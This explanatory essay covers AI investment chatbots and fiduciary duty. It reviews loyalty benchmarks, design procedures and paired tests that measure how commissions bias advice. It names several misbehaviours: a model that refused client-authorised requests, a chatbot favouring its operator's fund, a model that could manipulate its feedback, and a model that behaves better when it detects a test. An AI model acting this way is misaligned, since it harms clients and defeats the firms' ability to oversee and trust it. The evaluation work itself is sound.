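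Such clues may matter less than they appear to. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. Models predicted outcomes better when the text contained clues to the result, but their scores barely fell when the researchers masked the clues and retrained them. GPT-3.5 may therefore have understood something about fiduciary conduct, though its score of 78% is a poor measure of how much.

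The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Current models would very likely score higher, but nobody appears to have repeated it with them. The closest newer evidence comes from other areas of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the model disregarded sympathy, while the human judges gave it some weight. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law in another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply.

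These results suggest that models can apply law more consistently than judges do, but the results are less relevant to investment advice. Both tasks had an answer in existing law. A judge should also ignore how likable a defendant is, whereas much of an adviser's work is weighing a client's personal circumstances.

### Six steps for designing a fiduciary system

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, start from the firm's duty instead of the model's knowledge of law. They set out six steps for designing or auditing a system whose operator is a fiduciary:

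1. Establish the context, including the purpose of the service, the roles people have in it and the rules that apply.
2. Identify the principals, the people whose interests the system must serve. For an advisory firm, these are its clients.
3. Assess the principals' best interests, using data about them, a legal standard of what a reasonable person in their position would want, or both.
4. Decide how to combine those interests if there is more than one principal.
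5. Check loyalty, by aligning the system with the interests found in step 3 and meeting specific duties such as disclosing conflicts.
6. Check care, by taking the precautions expected in that profession. These include examining the assumptions the model falls back on when it has little data.

The third step is the hardest because a model that learns from behavior might conclude that a client who sells in every crash likes selling in crashes, when she may have hired an adviser to stop her. What people say they prefer also depends on how the question is worded. Benthall and Shekman advise against updating the system's goal continuously from live use, because the system could learn to manipulate the feedback. They imagine a social network that defends an addictive product by treating engagement as a sign of what users want, and suggest that a court might find this negligent. An advisory firm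 that rewarded its chatbot for daily use could be accused of the same negligence.

The fourth step fits investment advice poorly. An adviser owes its duty to each client separately, whereas a trustee may have to balance the interests of several beneficiaries of one trust. Suppose an update slightly improves the advice for 990,000 clients but puts far too much of the savings of 10,000 clients near retirement into stocks. The average quality of the advice may go up, but a firm that knew about the 10,000 and released the update anyway would breach its duty to them.

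Benthall and Shekman describe their procedure as "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. It is useful in practice because it makes a firm write down choices that engineers might otherwise make without noticing, such as what counts as a client's interest.

### Benchmarks and training for loyalty

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,298 examples and a method for training models on it. The paper defines loyalty as control over information. A loyal agent doesn't reveal facts that the other side could use against its client, and doesn't let planted claims displace the evidence its client authorized it to use. The financial advice scenarios test resistance to planted claims. The model sees manipulated material, such as a fabricated endorsement or false urgency, and must still choose the option the genuine evidence supports.

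Across the three areas that test this resistance, Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. Three small models with downloadable weights managed only 52% to 59%. The researchers then trained the small models by generating several answers to each prompt, scoring them and making the better answers more likely. For these tasks the score was

*R* = −1 + 1.5*D* + 0.5*F*,

where *D* is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and *F* is how well the genuine evidence supports the model's stated reasons, from 0 to 1. A right decision with fully supported reasons scores 1, and a right decision with unsupported reasons scores 0.5. A wrong decision scores at most −0.5, so a model can't make up for bad advice by explaining it well. Training raised correct decisions from 52% to 80% for one model and from 59% to 71% for another. The third improved from 54% to 66%, but simply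 prompting it to reason about loyalty had worked better, at 73%.

Training one of the small models on mathematics made it better at mathematics but no better at these decisions. Huang, Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that general capability doesn't guarantee loyalty. But the large commercial models beat the small ones by at least 25 points without any of this training, so something in how companies build better models seems to help.

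The benchmark's more serious limitation for this purpose is that the manipulation always comes from an outsider, while an adviser's duty of loyalty is mainly about the adviser's own interests. A model could reject a promoter's fake endorsement and still obey its operator's instruction to favor the operator's own fund.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests something closer to the legal duty. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini a written contract containing duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure, and tested it on 47 scenarios. A second model graded its responses as meeting the expected standard in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The reported 100% pass rate for resisting conflicts of interest is based on only three scenarios. The model also sometimes refused requests the client had authorized, which is a more informative result because an adviser that won't rebalance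 a portfolio when it should is also failing the client.

Ordinary code may be a better safeguard than training or instructions for some tasks. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) measured how well 17 open-weight models served a user through a platform whose interests conflicted with the user's. The models struggled more with the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules than with the ranking of options. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and adding a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap.

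### Changing one fact about the client

An advisory firm can test its chatbot by changing one fact in a client's file and comparing the advice. *One Size Fits None* found that models relied mainly on stated risk tolerance, so firms have reason to vary the other facts in the file.

The firm should write down what ought to happen before it runs the test, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. For a client with $90,000 and few other savings, it might expect the following:

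| Change to the file | Expected change in the advice |
|---|---|
| She needs the money in 2 years, not 20 | Far less in stocks |
| She owes $20,000 on credit cards | Pay off the debt before investing |
| She has a pension that covers her bills | More room for stocks |
| She has a different first name | None |

The expected change depends on the rest of the file. Credit card debt of $20,000 should greatly change the advice to this client but hardly affect the advice to someone with $2 million in cash. The firm also needs to run each unchanged file several times, since a model's answers vary between identical requests. If the stock share normally varies by four points, a three-point change after adding the debt probably means the debt had no effect.

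The firm needs to test the chatbot's questions as well as its recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how commercial interests can affect which questions a shopping agent asks. An investment chatbot could ask about growth, not ask when the client needs the money, and then give advice that fits her answers. The firm would miss this if it tested the chatbot only with complete client files. It could have another model play the client, but according to the same paper, simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people.

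### The same clients with and without a commission

A firm can test for a conflict of interest by changing what it earns. Suppose it runs 1,000 client files through its chatbot twice, with the same funds and fees. In the first run, the firm earns nothing extra from any fund. In the second, the chatbot's instructions mention a commission on the house fund. The chatbot recommends the house fund to 30% of clients in the first run and 42% in the second.

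If the two runs had used different clients, chance differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance variation, would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The 12-point gap is more than five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points.

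Because the clients are the same in both runs, the firm can be more precise by counting how many recommendations changed:

| | House fund with commission | Other fund with commission |
|---|---|---|
| House fund without commission | 270 | 30 |
| Other fund without commission | 150 | 550 |

The 820 clients who got the same recommendation twice reveal nothing about the commission's effect. Of the other 180, 150 moved to the house fund and 30 moved away. If the commission made no difference, the firm would expect about 90 each way. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, compares these two numbers. With *b* = 150, *c* = 30 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error of the gap is

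√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points, and the interval narrows to between about 9.5 and 14.5 points.

The commission changed the advice for a net 120 clients in every 1,000. If each of those 120 has $50,000 and the house fund costs them $275 a year more than a near-identical fund, together they lose $33,000 a year. For a firm with a million similar clients, the loss is $33 million a year.

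Detecting a smaller effect takes a larger test. If 40 of 1,000 clients moved to the house fund and 30 moved away, the gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 clients and the same rates, 400 would move to the fund and 300 away, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A small test that finds no effect therefore doesn't prove that the firm's commission has no influence.

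Liu (2026) ran a test of this kind on travel advice in *TourMart*. One model wrote recommendations to simulated travelers, either as a seller on commission or from a plain factual template. A second model played the travelers. Across 143 pairs, the sales messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, a net 11 travelers (McNemar's test, p = 0.003). With a different model playing the travelers, the gap was 3.5 points.

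An advisory firm should copy the pairing but not the whole design. Liu compared a sales message with a bare template, so persuasive writing in general, rather than the commission, may explain part of the gap. He also chose travelers who were close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary customers could be smaller.

The invented test also changes only the chatbot's instructions, so it can't detect bias from other sources. If the firm had trained the model on sales that earned commissions, the resulting bias would be present in both runs and would cancel out in the comparison. The 30% in the first run is a possible sign of such bias, because a careful adviser would hardly ever choose the house fund over a near-identical one that costs a twelfth as much. The firm could check by swapping the two funds' names while leaving their fees and holdings unchanged. Recommendations that followed the name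 would show a bias toward the brand.

Even a gap of zero wouldn't remove the need for disclosure, as *Robare* shows.

### Objections to the duty as a training goal

A model that can recognize disloyalty isn't necessarily loyal, and Nay accepts that predicting court decisions is only a first step. Recognition is still useful in a separate program that checks advice before the client sees it, but when breaches are rare, most of the program's warnings can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are breaches, and the checker judges both good and bad advice correctly 90% of the time. It catches 90 breaches and wrongly flags 990 sound recommendations, so only about 8% of its warnings are right. Staff who review these warnings may soon stop taking them seriously.

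A second objection is that a fiduciary must be legally accountable, and a model can't be. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that the companies that design and deploy the system can owe the duty instead. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would place it on both the developer and the company that offers the agent to users. The Advisers Act already imposes the duty on companies that are advisers. Extending it to other companies would require new law, and the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, was still a discussion draft in August.

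Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes making a model's answers serve the user from making the developer's choices serve the user. A firm could correct every biased recommendation and still have a reason to reintroduce the bias in the next version. In Lange's view, a developer can breach its obligations even if no user comes to harm. Training a model to be loyal therefore carries out only part of the firm's duty, and the firm still has to deal with its own incentives.

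Others worry that a flaw in a model can reach all of a firm's clients at once. The firm can reduce the risk by giving a new version to 1% of its clients first and comparing its advice with the old version's. A correction also reaches everyone at once, which is hard to do with a hundred human advisers. But a correction doesn't help clients whose agent has already sold their investments.

A model may also behave better when it can tell it's being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted. A model could learn something similar without anyone intending it, if test files look artificial and developers reward good behavior on them. Firms can best guard against this by building tests from real conversations, with clients' names removed, and comparing test results with live advice. If the chatbot recommends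 the house fund to 30% of test clients but 42% of similar real ones, the firm shouldn't trust the test.

Finally, courts decide cases on their particular facts, so a good average test result doesn't show that a firm met its duty to a given client. If a chatbot with a 99% pass rate puts a client's rent for next year into stocks, the firm may still have breached its duty to her, because it owes that duty to each client individually. The average is still relevant to whether the firm was negligent under section 206(2), though the test records would count against a firm that found the 12-point gap and left the chatbot running.
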